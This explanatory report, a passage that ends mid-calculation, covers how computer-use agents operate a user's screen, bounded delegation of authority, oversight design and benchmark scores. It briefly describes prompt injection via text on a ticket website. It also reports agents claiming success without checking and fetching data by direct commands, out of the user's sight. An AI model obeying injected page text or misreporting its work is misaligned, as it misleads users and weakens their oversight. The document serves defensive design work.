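# Trust, personalisation and safe delegation in AI agents that operate a user's screen

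## How an agent reads a screen and acts on it

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through the graphical interface that people use. It perceives the screen, usually through screenshots, and acts by clicking, typing and scrolling. A browser agent is a computer-use agent that works only inside a web browser. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent works out and carries out the steps, often in accounts where the user has already logged in. Access to those accounts makes the agent more useful, but it also makes its mistakes more serious, since it could press the wrong button in someone's mailbox or bank account.

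### From advice to action

An ordinary chatbot gives advice that a person then carries out. Someone who asks it how to find a cheap train ticket reads the steps and presses the buttons, so they have a chance to catch bad advice before it does harm. A computer-use agent presses the buttons itself, and by default nobody reviews its steps first. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, a 2026 review of 87 systems by Sager, Meyer and colleagues, uses this difference to define the field. It includes any system whose output operates the interface directly and excludes chatbots that only tell a human what to do.

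*How Smart Is Your GUI Agent?* (Feng and Chen, 2026) describes six levels of autonomy, from Level 0, where the user makes every click, to Level 5, where an agent could run any software unaided. Software at Level 1 only makes suggestions, like the writing hints in Gmail. A Level 3 agent completes a task of several steps but stops and waits when something unexpected comes up, such as a request for a new permission. A Level 4 agent works across several applications and rarely needs help. Feng and Chen judged that most agents in practical use were between Levels 1 and 3, with the newest ones approaching Level 4.

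Scripts have long been able to click through software, but they follow fixed instructions and work poorly when a page's layout changes. Today's agents became widely known when Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could move a cursor and type. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, dates the release to 22 October 2024 in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*. Developers had previously built special tools to suit their models, but Anthropic wrote in *Developing a computer use model* that it could now "make the model fit the tools". OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, a browser agent. According to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent*, Operator's model works with the buttons, menus and text fields that people see and needs no special connection to the website.

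This had become a consumer feature by 19 November 2026, when Google added computer use to its Gemini app for Mac. The agent works in a background window while the user does something else, and the user chooses which apps it may access (Deutscher, 2026, *Google adds computer use capabilities to Gemini's Mac app*). Rival agents from Meta and OpenAI can keep working in the cloud after the user's computer goes offline. The user may therefore not be looking at the screen while the agent works.

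### One turn of the cycle

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a train ticket to York for Friday morning, spending less than £60. The user is already logged in to a ticket seller's website, and the account has a saved payment card.

The agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that captures screenshots, carries out the model's actions and enforces limits on steps and permissions. The model never operates the computer directly. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, describes a set-up in which the model requests an action, such as a left click at position (512, 742), and the developer's harness performs it and sends back the result. Any limit that must hold even when the model misjudges something therefore has to be enforced outside the model, by the harness or by the service the agent is using.

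Each cycle starts with a screenshot. *MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents as personal assistants, describes a typical harness. At each step, the harness gives the model a 1280-by-800-pixel screenshot of the whole desktop, the user's request and a text record of every action so far.

The model then interprets the picture and chooses an action. In the ticket example it has to recognise a list of departures, read the fares, and settle on something like "select the 9.15 at £54". Sager and colleagues write this choice as

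*a*ₜ ~ π( · | *o*ₜ, *i*, *h*ₜ)

where *a*ₜ is the action at step *t*, *o*ₜ the current observation, *i* the user's instruction and *h*ₜ the history of earlier observations and actions. The symbol π stands for the policy, the rule that turns those inputs into an action; here the policy is the model. The tilde means that the model draws the action from a probability distribution, so the same screen and the same request can lead to different clicks on different runs. The observation is also only a part of the computer's real state, because a screenshot shows the front window and nothing of what is running behind it.

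Before the computer can carry out an action such as "Select the 9.15", the agent has to turn it into a pair of screen coordinates, a step called grounding. Vision models used to be poor at this, so many research agents used other software to draw numbered boxes around the clickable elements, and the model chose a box by its number. Sager and colleagues expected this workaround to fade as models improved, and Anthropic's current tool does take plain coordinates. Small targets are still difficult. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives the example of a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a high-resolution display, which shrinks to about 5 pixels once the harness has reduced the image to 1280 by 720. A zoom action lets the model inspect part of the screen at full resolution before it clicks.

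Next the harness executes the action. If it shrank the screenshot, it must first scale the coordinates back up. For a laptop screen of 1512 by 982 pixels, the formula in Anthropic's documentation gives a scale of about 0.88, so a click that the model places at (640, 410) belongs at about (727, 466) on the display. A harness that skips the conversion clicks 56 pixels too high, which on a page of train departures could easily select a different train.

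Finally, the harness captures a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model stops requesting actions or the run reaches a limit, which in MyPCBench is 100 model calls. The new screenshot matters because the harness may respond to a click with only "OK", which confirms that the click happened but not that it landed on the right train. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking, and recommends instructing it to examine a screenshot after each step.

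Two features of the cycle affect supervision. First, the agent sees a series of screenshots, which Anthropic in 2024 likened to a "flipbook", so it can miss a notification that appears and vanishes between two of them. Second, newer agents do not always take a screenshot between actions. Anthropic's current tool lets the model request several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. This saves time, but if the first click misses, the typing may go into the wrong field. A batch can also complete a whole purchase within one turn, so Anthropic tells developers who want a person to confirm important actions to place the check before each action in the batch.

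### What drops out of memory

Each screenshot takes up roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, the units in which a model processes text and images, so a run with 100 screenshots would use roughly 100,000 to 180,000 tokens on images alone. Harnesses save space by discarding old screenshots. The MyPCBench harness keeps the full text history of actions but only the 20 latest screenshots, and replaces each older one with a short text placeholder.

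The text history records what the agent did, but much less of what it saw. For example, the agent might see the £54 fare on its sixth screen, notice that it is "non-refundable", and then check the user's calendar and a rival ticket seller. By the thirtieth screen, the image of that fare is gone. The history still contains the coordinates of a click, but it includes the price and refund condition only if the model wrote them down at the time. If it didn't, the agent can go back and look again or continue from a guess.

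Sager and colleagues point out that discarding observations works well enough on current benchmarks but removes information needed for harder tasks, in which the agent has to combine things it saw at different times. If they are right, short tests understate the loss. Anthropic likewise considers a simple buffer of recent screenshots adequate for tasks of up to about 50 actions. For longer tasks, it recommends that the model first write a summary of the session that repeats the user's instructions word for word, because an agent that loses them will drift from the task. For its newest models, Anthropic now advises developers to use smaller images and summaries instead of removing individual screenshots, because removing a screenshot also invalidates reasoning the model recorded afterwards.

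Like everything else in the model's memory, the user's £60 limit is text that could be lost each time the memory is shortened. Unless someone has also built the limit into the harness or the payment system, it works only if that text is kept and the model follows it when it pays.

### Pixels, accessibility trees and APIs

Screenshots are one of three main ways for an agent to find out what a program is doing. Their great advantage is that almost every program made for people displays something on a screen, so an agent that uses screenshots can work with software whose makers never planned for agents. But screenshots sometimes leave out what the agent needs. Anthropic describes dropdown menus that the operating system draws outside the captured browser page, so the agent appears to fail at a menu it cannot see.

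The second way to read a screen is through the accessibility tree, a structured list of interface elements that operating systems and browsers produce for screen readers, the programs that read a page aloud to blind users. Some agents read this list instead of the image or alongside it. For example, each line of an excerpt in Anthropic's *Browser use tool* gives an element's type, label and reference, as in a button with the label "Search" and the reference "ref_4". An agent can then use the reference to press the element without estimating its coordinates.

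The list is only as good as the descriptions in it, and developers often leave them out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, counted descriptions in two large collections of Android screens that researchers use to train and test agents. In the 2024 collection, 57% of the elements counted as needing a description had one. For input controls such as text fields, switches and checkboxes, the share was 27%, or 31% if the hint text inside empty fields is included. The overall share in the 2017 collection was 18%, but the two collections cover different apps, so the difference does not measure progress. These figures are lower bounds, because the count includes some decorative images that need no description. Even so, input controls, which an agent uses to enter dates and card numbers, are the least likely to have a description.

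A tree can also be out of date. *Tactile* (2026), which proposes an agent that reads the tree first and falls back on vision, reports that real applications often expose trees that are "incomplete, noisy, stale, or misleading". On the web, references to elements in the tree may last only until the page changes. Sager and colleagues find the Windows tree generally poorer than web page code or the Android equivalent, and conclude that a versatile agent should work from images. *Tactile* in effect rejects the choice between trees and images. Its approach has an advantage for delegation, because a named button gives the harness something to log and check that a pair of coordinates does not.

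The third way is to bypass the visible interface and use an application programming interface, or API, which is a set of commands that one program offers to another, such as a command that lists emails or creates a calendar event. The API returns labelled data, and the agent can't misclick because it doesn't use buttons. But not every program has an API, and an API may cover only some of what the program can do. Using one can also leave the user with nothing to watch. Jang and colleagues found that the two Claude models they tested sometimes fetched an application's data with direct commands when the task called for work in the application itself. In one run, the agent queried a project-planning program at length this way and never opened the three projects concerned.

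For trust, the most important difference between the channels is how much the harness can learn from each about whether an action is permitted. A command to buy a ticket could carry its price as a separate field, and a harness could refuse any value over 60. A click at (640, 410) has the same form whether the button underneath is labelled "Search" or "Pay now". The accessibility tree helps a little by supplying the button's name, but the website's developer wrote that name, and a button called "Continue" may also add travel insurance.

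Screenshots don't reliably show where their contents came from either. The fare, an advertisement beside it and the preview of a stranger's email all reach the model in one flat image. This allows prompt injection, in which an attacker places text or images in content the agent reads to make it follow someone other than its user. For example, a line on the ticket page might tell AI assistants to choose a "verified" fare on another site. Anthropic trains its models to resist such text and scans screenshots for it, but its documentation still warns that Claude will in some circumstances follow commands found on a page against the user's instructions. Trees and APIs are open to the same attack wherever they pass on text that outsiders wrote.

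### Three questions in one request

The request for a ticket under £60 raises three questions that are easy to run together.

To do the task, the agent has to find the right Friday, match each click to the right element on the screen, notice if the site has logged the user out, and recognise whether the payment went through. An agent that buys a ticket for the wrong week has failed at the task, however well it understood its user.

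The agent has to work out which ticket this user wants, since several may cost less than £60. One leaves at 5.50, another allows no refund, and a third is cheap only with a railcard. The user may also have a habit that nobody mentioned but that shows in old bookings, emails and the calendar. To find it, the agent has to read more of the user's private data than the purchase itself requires.

The request plainly allows the agent to buy one ticket. It is less clear whether the agent may add a £7 seat reservation to a £54 fare, join a loyalty scheme to get a discount, or open the user's mailbox to fetch a login code. Bounded authority is permission to act for someone within stated limits on purpose, resources, amount and time. Here, that could mean permission to buy a ticket for this journey, using this account and card, for less than £60, today. An action outside what the user asked for is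 overreach, whether or not it causes harm. Making an agent more capable does not settle what it may do, and can make the question more pressing, because a more capable agent can complete the purchase in more ways that the user never agreed to.

How closely a user should watch an agent depends on how reliable it is for the task in hand. Calibrated trust is reliance that matches this reliability, so it should vary from task to task. Anthropic cautions that its agent may be less reliable in niche applications, or when a task involves several applications at once. Someone who has seen it buy a dozen tickets correctly from one large seller has good reason to leave it alone there, but much less reason to do so on a small foreign railway's website.

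## What theory says a limited grant of authority must contain

Someone who asks an agent to buy a train ticket to York lends it a logged-in account and a payment card. In the 1970s, computer scientists wrote rules for lending authority to programs, and recent proposals for AI agents build on them.

### Only the access the job needs

The best-known rule is least privilege, meaning a program should have no more access than its job requires. *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics* (Saltzer, 1973) credits David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency with suggesting it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes it among eight design principles. *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) still presented those eight to computer security students. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for the rule was that narrow access limits the damage from an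 accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse.

To buy the ticket, the agent has to search for trains and pay. The logged-in account probably also lets it cancel other bookings, change the password and read the user's home address. A website that gives every logged-in visitor all these powers gives the agent far more privilege than the job needs, unless the harness or the payment card limits what the agent can do.

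Two other principles from the 1975 list apply directly to agents. Under "fail-safe defaults", a system starts from no access and lists what it permits. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred this to a list of prohibitions because a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, which somebody soon notices, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, possibly without anyone noticing. Under "complete mediation", the system checks every access against current authority instead of relying on remembered results. An agent that had permission to use the card at nine o'clock should not assume the permission still holds at ten, because the user may have changed their mind.

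Their glossary also contains a precursor to runtime approval, which means asking the user to allow or refuse a particular action just before it happens. They called it a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which gives a person the chance to use judgment.

### The confused deputy

Least privilege doesn't stop a program from misusing access that it does need. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write files in its own directory, which held both its usage statistics and the company's billing records. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. When one user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote the billing records.

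The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and no way to indicate which it was using. Tymshare added a command for choosing between them, but some applications needed more than two sources. The rules for opening a file also grew until Hardy needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s to write them down.

Hardy's preferred remedy was a capability, an unforgeable ticket that identifies an object and proves the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for one output file, so the compiler could never apply the company's authority to a file name the user had chosen.

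A computer-use agent is in a similar position when it follows instructions from a web page using the permissions of the user's account. If text on the page leads the agent to buy a more expensive ticket, the payment goes through in the user's name. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) cites the confused deputy as a reason to grant sensitive permissions only when a task needs them and only until the task ends.

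For the York ticket, the closest thing to a capability would be a single-use payment card that works only at this seller and only for less than £60. The card would block a £200 purchase or a payment to another site. It would not stop a misled agent from buying a £59 ticket to the wrong city, because narrow authority limits the damage an agent can do but does not prevent mistakes within those limits.

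### How far to rely on it

The user also has to decide how closely to check the agent's work within those limits. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes two ways to get this wrong. Misuse is relying on automation where it isn't reliable enough, and disuse is rejecting automation that could have done the job. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when it is impractical to understand a system completely. This is normally the case for someone who lets a language model operate their browser.

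They also cautioned that reliance is often a matter of degree. The ticket buyer could let the agent search for trains unattended but check the basket before it pays. The buyer might also trust it to read prices but still check the date.

Tomašev and colleagues say that to calibrate their trust, a person must have an accurate mental model of the system's performance or be able to look it up in a form they can understand. They note that AI models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong, so an agent's assurance that it has found the right train is weak evidence. People's trust can also collapse after one unexpected error. A user who abandons the agent after a single bad booking may be moving straight from misuse to disuse.

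### When to act, ask or stop

Suppose the agent has found a £54 ticket but isn't sure the user wants it. It can buy the ticket, ask the user or stop. In his 1999 work on mixed-initiative interfaces, where either the user or the software can take the next step, Eric Horvitz treated such choices as a comparison of expected values.

Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action. A right action gains *G*, a wrong one loses *L*, and doing nothing gives 0. A question costs *c* in time and attention. If the user always answers correctly, the agent goes ahead after asking only when the action is wanted. The average results are:

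- Act: *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*
- Ask: *pG* − *c*
- Stop: 0

Acting is therefore better than stopping when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, the expected loss from a wrong action. Asking is better than acting when that expected loss is greater than *c*, and better than stopping when *pG* is greater than *c*.

Take *G* = 10, *L* = 90 and *c* = 1, so that a wrong purchase hurts nine times as much as a right one helps. An agent that can't ask should act only when *p* is above 0.90, but one that can ask should do so whenever *p* is between 0.10 and about 0.989. An agent that is 95% sure should still ask, because asking is worth 8.5 on average and acting is worth 5.

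The agent has less reason to ask when mistakes are easy to undo. If the ticket were refundable and *L* fell to 10, the agent should ask only between 0.10 and 0.90 and act without asking above 0.90. Tomašev and colleagues treat reversibility as one of the main characteristics of a task for a similar reason. They would impose stricter controls on sending an external email than on drafting one.

This assumes that the user reads the question. Suppose instead that the user always approves wanted actions but also approves a share *e* of the unwanted ones without noticing. Asking is then worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*eL* − *c*, and the range in which asking is best shrinks quickly as *e* rises.

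| Share of unwanted actions the user approves | Asking is best when *p* is between |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 and 0.989 |
| 10% | 0.53 and 0.988 |
| 20% | 0.68 and 0.986 |
| 50% | 0.84 and 0.978 |
| 89% or more | never |

Most of the change is at the lower end. With a careful user, an agent that is 50% sure should ask, and the question is worth 4. If the user approves one in five unwanted actions, the same question is worth −5, and the agent should drop the action instead. Asking then does harm, because the user may approve an unwanted action that the agent would otherwise have dropped. Later sections consider experiments on how carefully people answer.

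The formula also treats each question separately, but in practice questions affect one another. Tomašev and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests start approving them by habit. A question about a trivial click may therefore raise *e* for a later question about payment, and *c* doesn't include that effect. This is a reason to save questions for actions with a large *L*, even where the formula would allow more.

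The answer also depends on *p*, which the agent has to estimate. With these numbers, an agent that estimates *p* at 99% will act. If it is right only 95% of the time, acting is worth 5 on average, while asking would have been worth 8.5. Stopping can also be worth less than 0. For example, an agent that cancels an old ticket and then stops before buying the new one leaves the user worse off than before.

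### Levels of autonomy

Developers usually settle how often an agent asks the user by choosing a level of autonomy. Scales of autonomy are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. For agents, it adopts the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines each level by the user's role.

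At the lowest level of agent autonomy, the user is an operator who books a train ticket with suggestions from the agent. A collaborator shares the work with the agent and can take over at any time. A consultant lets the agent lead but answers questions about preferences, such as whether an early train is acceptable. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs approval for a consequential action. An observer can read the log, but their only control is an emergency off-switch.

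At the consultant level, the agent asks what sort of ticket the user would like, while at the approver level it picks the 9.15 and asks for a yes or no. The yes-or-no question takes less effort to answer, but it is also easier to answer without thinking. Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping as an open problem at the approver level.

Their central argument is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple task. The six-level scale by Feng and Chen (a different Feng) combines the two, since its higher levels describe agents that can handle more complicated work. That makes the scale useful for tracking progress, but keeping autonomy and capability separate is more useful to a user deciding what to permit.

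An autonomy level still defines only how much the user takes part, not what the agent may use. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs constantly in the background without supervision but can only use a calculator, so it has high autonomy but little power to do harm. An agent with access to someone's bank account could be much more dangerous even if it asked about every payment. A grant therefore has to specify the agent's powers as well as its autonomy level.

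### The train ticket as an explicit grant

The table shows the request for a York ticket written as a grant of bounded authority. These terms are reasonable, but another user might write different ones.

| Part of the grant | Terms | What the plain request leaves unsaid |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Buy one adult single from the user's home station to York, leaving this Friday between 7 a.m. and noon | Single or return, the starting station, and how early "morning" begins |
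| Account | Use the user's account with this ticket seller, and no other site | Whether the agent may shop around |
| Spending limit | Pay less than £60 in total, fees and extras included, with the saved card | Whether a seat reservation or booking fee counts |
| Expiry | Stop after one purchase, or at 6 p.m. today | How long the agent may keep looking |
| Forbidden actions | Do not change account details or other bookings, join a loyalty scheme, buy insurance or open the mailbox | Whether these are acceptable steps towards a cheaper ticket |
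| When to ask | Ask before buying a non-refundable ticket, if the site wants a login code, or if these terms do not cover the case | Which choices the user wants to make |
| How to revoke | A stop button halts the agent and ends its access to the account and card | Whether closing the window is enough |
| What is logged | Keep the fares seen, every change made, every question and answer, and the receipt | Whether the user will have any record to check |

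A grant of authority can combine a spending limit with an expiry time. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives an example in which Alice lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The permission then expires automatically, so Alice doesn't have to remember to withdraw it. The scheme records Alice's ownership of the agent separately from this permission, because ownership determines who is responsible for the agent, while delegation gives it a temporary right to act.

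Revoking the agent's authority by pressing stop prevents further actions, but it doesn't reverse a payment the seller has already taken. The log has to include the fares the agent saw, because a list of its clicks would omit them.

Even eight rows of terms don't cover every case. If the seller offers two tickets that split the journey at Doncaster, for £41 in total, the user would probably be delighted, but the purpose allows only one ticket. If engineering works replace half the route with a bus, a user with a heavy suitcase might mind a good deal, but the terms don't cover buses. Adding a clause for each case leads back to Hardy's fourteen "and"s and "or"s, and every new exception can permit something the author didn't intend.

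A default helps when the terms of a grant don't cover a case. In the grant above, the default is to ask, which applies the 1975 preference for starting from no permission. But the agent first has to recognise that the case is not covered. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. They want agents that can step outside this zone and scrutinise a request that is permitted but ambiguous. That takes judgment, so a written grant reduces the need to trust the model's judgment but doesn't eliminate it.

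### Where a person can step in

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for deciding where such controls belong. It divides an agent's architecture into perception, decision and execution, and its life into creation, deployment, operation and maintenance. The purpose is to distinguish where a failure appears from where it began. If the agent joins a loyalty scheme, the failure appears during operation, but the cause may be a developer who gave it excessive permissions at deployment, or training that rewarded finishing quickly over checking with the user.

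Chen and colleagues describe five forms of oversight for a running agent. One, the plan preview, shows the user the intended steps before anything consequential happens. It could show that the agent plans to open the mailbox, but not a fare the agent hasn't found yet.

Step confirmation stops the agent before an action that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the normal scope. However, a page can change between the approval and the click. If the user approves £54 and the fare rises to £64 before the agent pays, the approval should no longer count. The harness therefore needs to attach each approval to a specific price and check the price again before paying.

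Interruption lets the user pause the agent or take over, which helps only if the user is watching or gets an alert in time. Explanation records why the agent considers a step appropriate. This helps in spotting misunderstandings, but it is weak evidence of what caused the action. Tomašev and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasoning doesn't always match its internal state.

The last form is a preference for reversible actions, such as saving a draft or doing a dry run. The ticket agent could put the £54 fare in the basket and leave it there, or choose a refundable ticket when the difference in price is small. Preferring reversible actions lowers *L* without depending on the user's attention, an advantage over confirmation when people answer carelessly.

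Chen and colleagues propose matching the amount of oversight to the possible harm. For low-risk browsing, a log and a check afterwards may be enough, while high-impact actions such as transferring money or deleting files generally need a preview, a confirmation or explicit approval. A task's difficulty is a poor guide to how much oversight it needs, since an agent may take forty harmless steps to find the cheapest route and then pay for the wrong one with a single click.

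### How tight the limits should be

The argument for tight limits is strongest where nobody can predict how the agent will fail. A spending cap limits losses equally well whether the agent misreads a price, encounters a malicious page or loses its instructions, so nobody has to identify the cause beforehand. The cap also holds when the user is tired or absent, provided something outside the model enforces it. A later section covers systems that try to do this.

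However, setting limits can take more effort than delegating saves. Most people could buy a train ticket in less time than it takes to write the table above. Tomašev and colleagues call the effort of negotiating, specifying and checking a task "delegation overhead". They accept that it can exceed the value of a short, routine task, and would let such tasks skip the full procedure. Limits can also make the agent fail. If the site emails a login code and the agent isn't allowed to open the mailbox, the user has to be available to fetch it, which may be what they hoped to avoid by delegating. Hardy had the same trouble at Tymshare, where each new restriction broke legitimate programs.

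Standing rules answer part of this objection. A standing rule sets in advance whether the agent may take a whole class of actions, must ask first, or must never take them. Someone who travels every week could write the terms for rail bookings once and change only the date and destination. Tomašev and colleagues favour standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse, and temporary, narrowly scoped ones where the stakes are high. The drawback is that a rule written for a £54 ticket in March may still be in force when the agent books a holiday in August.

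The two sides disagree less when each limit is considered separately. A total price cap and an expiry time take the user a few seconds to set and rarely block an honest purchase. A ban on reading email protects a lot of private data but will sometimes prevent the agent from finishing the task. Requiring approval for every click removes most of the benefit of delegating, and also some of the protection if it leads users to answer carelessly. So it makes sense to be strict about money, deletion, messages to other people and private data, and relaxed about searching public timetables.

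Theory can identify these requirements, but it can't show that any particular agent meets them. Chen and colleagues offer no formal safety proof and find no single defence that the literature supports as sufficient. *AESP* (2026), which proposes a protocol for payments by agents, describes the delegation framework of Tomašev and colleagues as conceptual and its implementation as still open. Saltzer and Schroeder explained the difficulty in 1975. Preventing *all* unauthorised actions is a negative requirement, and no complete method then existed for building a large general-purpose system that met it. A hundred correct purchases would show that an agent can buy train tickets, but not that it will always stay within the limit.

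## How often agents finish tasks in benchmarks

A user needs to know whether an agent can do the job before asking whether it will stay within its limits. The main evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks marked in a fixed way.

### Two-minute tasks

OSWorld, the best-known benchmark for computer use, has 369 tasks in ordinary desktop software such as LibreOffice, Chrome and the image editor GIMP. Most are short. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) reports that they take a person a median of about two minutes and an agent an average of about 30 steps. When the agent stops, a script checks the final state of the computer. If the task were to sort a spreadsheet, for example, the script would open the saved file and check the order of the rows. The agent either passes or fails, regardless of the steps it took.

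OSWorld-Verified is a revised version of OSWorld with an official results table. Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of its tasks in an official run dated 1 August 2026, according to the copy of the table in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). In June, R&D World (2026) reported a similar figure, 85.0%, from Anthropic's own system card. A year earlier, OpenAI's computer-use-preview model completed 30.5% with the same limit of 100 steps. The highest score in the table is 90.2%, from an agent framework that can write code as well as click.

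People completed 72.4% of the tasks in the original OSWorld study. Future Humanism (2026) cited that figure in March, when GPT-5.4 became the first general-purpose model to beat it, with 75%. The gap between 72.4% and 86.0% is too wide to be luck, since a single run on 369 tasks has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. The best models therefore do at least as well on short, well-defined desktop tasks as the people in that study.

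That doesn't make them better than a particular user at that user's own work. The human figure predates the revision of the tasks, and it describes people doing set exercises, not jobs they do every week in software they know. A pass rate also doesn't show how people and agents fail. Someone who can't find a menu option usually knows that the job is unfinished, whereas an agent may report success. An 86% pass rate still means about one failure in seven, so an agent that booked a commuter's train every week would get it wrong about once every seven weeks.

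### An hour and a half of work

XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026 because scores on the older benchmark had risen so high. It contains 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls (requests to the harness, such as a click) per task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 253 steps per task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with about 46 on MyPCBench.

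The researchers built 31 websites for the tasks, including an email service, a bank, a team chat and a visa application portal. They filled the sites with consistent records about one person, so a payment in the bank matches a receipt in the mailbox. When necessary information is missing or contradictory, the agent can ask a simulated user, which is a language model that answers only from a fixed set of facts. Some tasks also change while the agent is working, when a new email or chat message arrives.

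Changing environments and the need to ask the user a question both matter a great deal for delegation, but they are rare in the benchmark. XLANG Lab tagged ten tasks with the first and six with the second. Trained annotators devised about 90% of the tasks, often after learning the software from tutorials and documentation. Two people then completed each task to confirm that it was possible. The tasks are much closer to office work than OSWorld's were, though they are not a representative sample of it.

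Marking is also finer, with about 27 checks per task on average. Binary completion is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every check, and the partial score is the average share of checks passed. Most checks inspect files and records directly. A language model grades what a script can't, such as whether an email suits its context, and these grades make up 11.5% of the total score.

### The expense claim

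One task begins with the instruction "Please help me submit a reimbursement claim in the ExpenseFlow system." The company's reimbursement guide is already open, and the agent has to read it to learn which account codes to use and which documents to upload. It then has to fill in a form on an old-fashioned web portal.

Receipts and e-tickets are in the mailbox, and the travel charges are in the bank account. The agent has to match them and extract the right amount from messy receipts. The form also requires employee details that the agent hasn't been given but can find in an earlier expense report.

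While the agent works, an email arrives that changes what belongs in the claim, so the agent has to notice it and revisit its earlier decisions. The documents also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve. A careful assistant would ask the user about it, then review the whole claim and submit it.

Claude Opus 4.7 read the account-code rules, checked the bank charges and submitted the report, but by then it had lost some exact details of the daily allowance and the attachments. XLANG Lab attributes this kind of loss to agents keeping such details only in their compressed reasoning, where something read early can disappear before the agent reaches the final form. The same problem occurs when the £54 fare drops out of an agent's screenshot history.

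### Results at launch

The best system at launch, Claude Opus 4.8 with several tool calls allowed per step, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 had a fairly similar partial score of 49.5% but completed only 13.0% of the tasks. Opus 4.8 had scored much higher on OSWorld-Verified, at 83.5%.

Completing tasks was also expensive. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, or roughly $350 per finished task. GPT-5.5 cost about $25 per attempt and just under $200 per finished task. The models did worst on the longest tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of the models that XLANG Lab compared by task length completed any that take more than 163 minutes.

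### Scores since then

Scores rose quickly over the following five months. The table shows results from a Steel.dev tracker as of late November 2026.

| System | Partial score | Binary completion | Who ran it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular, a co-author of the benchmark |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | None listed | OpenAI, on the offline subset |
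| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI, also a co-author |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta, in its own harness |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | XLANG Lab, on the June release |

The scores in the table aren't directly comparable because the companies tested under different conditions. Fable 5.1 leads on both measures, but Anthropic changed the tasks and the grading for that run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives this as the reason its comparison leaves that score out and uses Claude results from the official settings. OpenAI used only the tasks that work without internet access. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% on that subset and 62.6% in the company's earlier launch figures.

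An August release changed some of the benchmark's tasks and checks, so scores from June and September may not be comparable. The graders also differed. For checks that need judgment, XLANG Lab used Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Anthropic used Opus 4.8.

The step budget can change whether one model seems better than another. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) gives Opus 4.7 a partial score of 20.3% after 150 steps, 39.8% after 300 and 49.1% after 500. GPT-5.5 scores 46.7%, 49.5% and 49.5% with the same budgets. GPT-5.5 therefore scores more than twice as high at 150 steps, but the two are nearly level at 500. A step can also involve different amounts of work, because GPT-5.5 can make several tool calls in one step, while Opus 4.7 made one at a time in these runs.

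The choice of score matters as much. Simular's agent is six points ahead of Muse Spark on partial score but finishes fewer tasks. For someone who wants finished work, binary completion is the better first measure. The highest binary completion rate Steel.dev lists without Anthropic's modifications is Muse Spark's 32.0%.

Steel.dev did not list either of November's new flagship models. Anthropic announced one in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI presented the other as better at computer use in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, provides indirect evidence. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 above Fable 5.2, whose result leaves out nine tasks. But only 34%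 of the benchmark's public tasks mainly use graphical software, so a higher score may come largely from better coding or research.

### How small errors add up

A simple calculation helps to explain why the same model can do so well on short tasks and so badly on long ones. Suppose a task has *n* steps, each goes right with probability *r*, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of finishing is then *r*ⁿ. If 318 steps lead to 20.6% completion,

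*r* = 0.206^(1/318) ≈ 0.995

so each step would be about 99.5% reliable, with one error in every 200.

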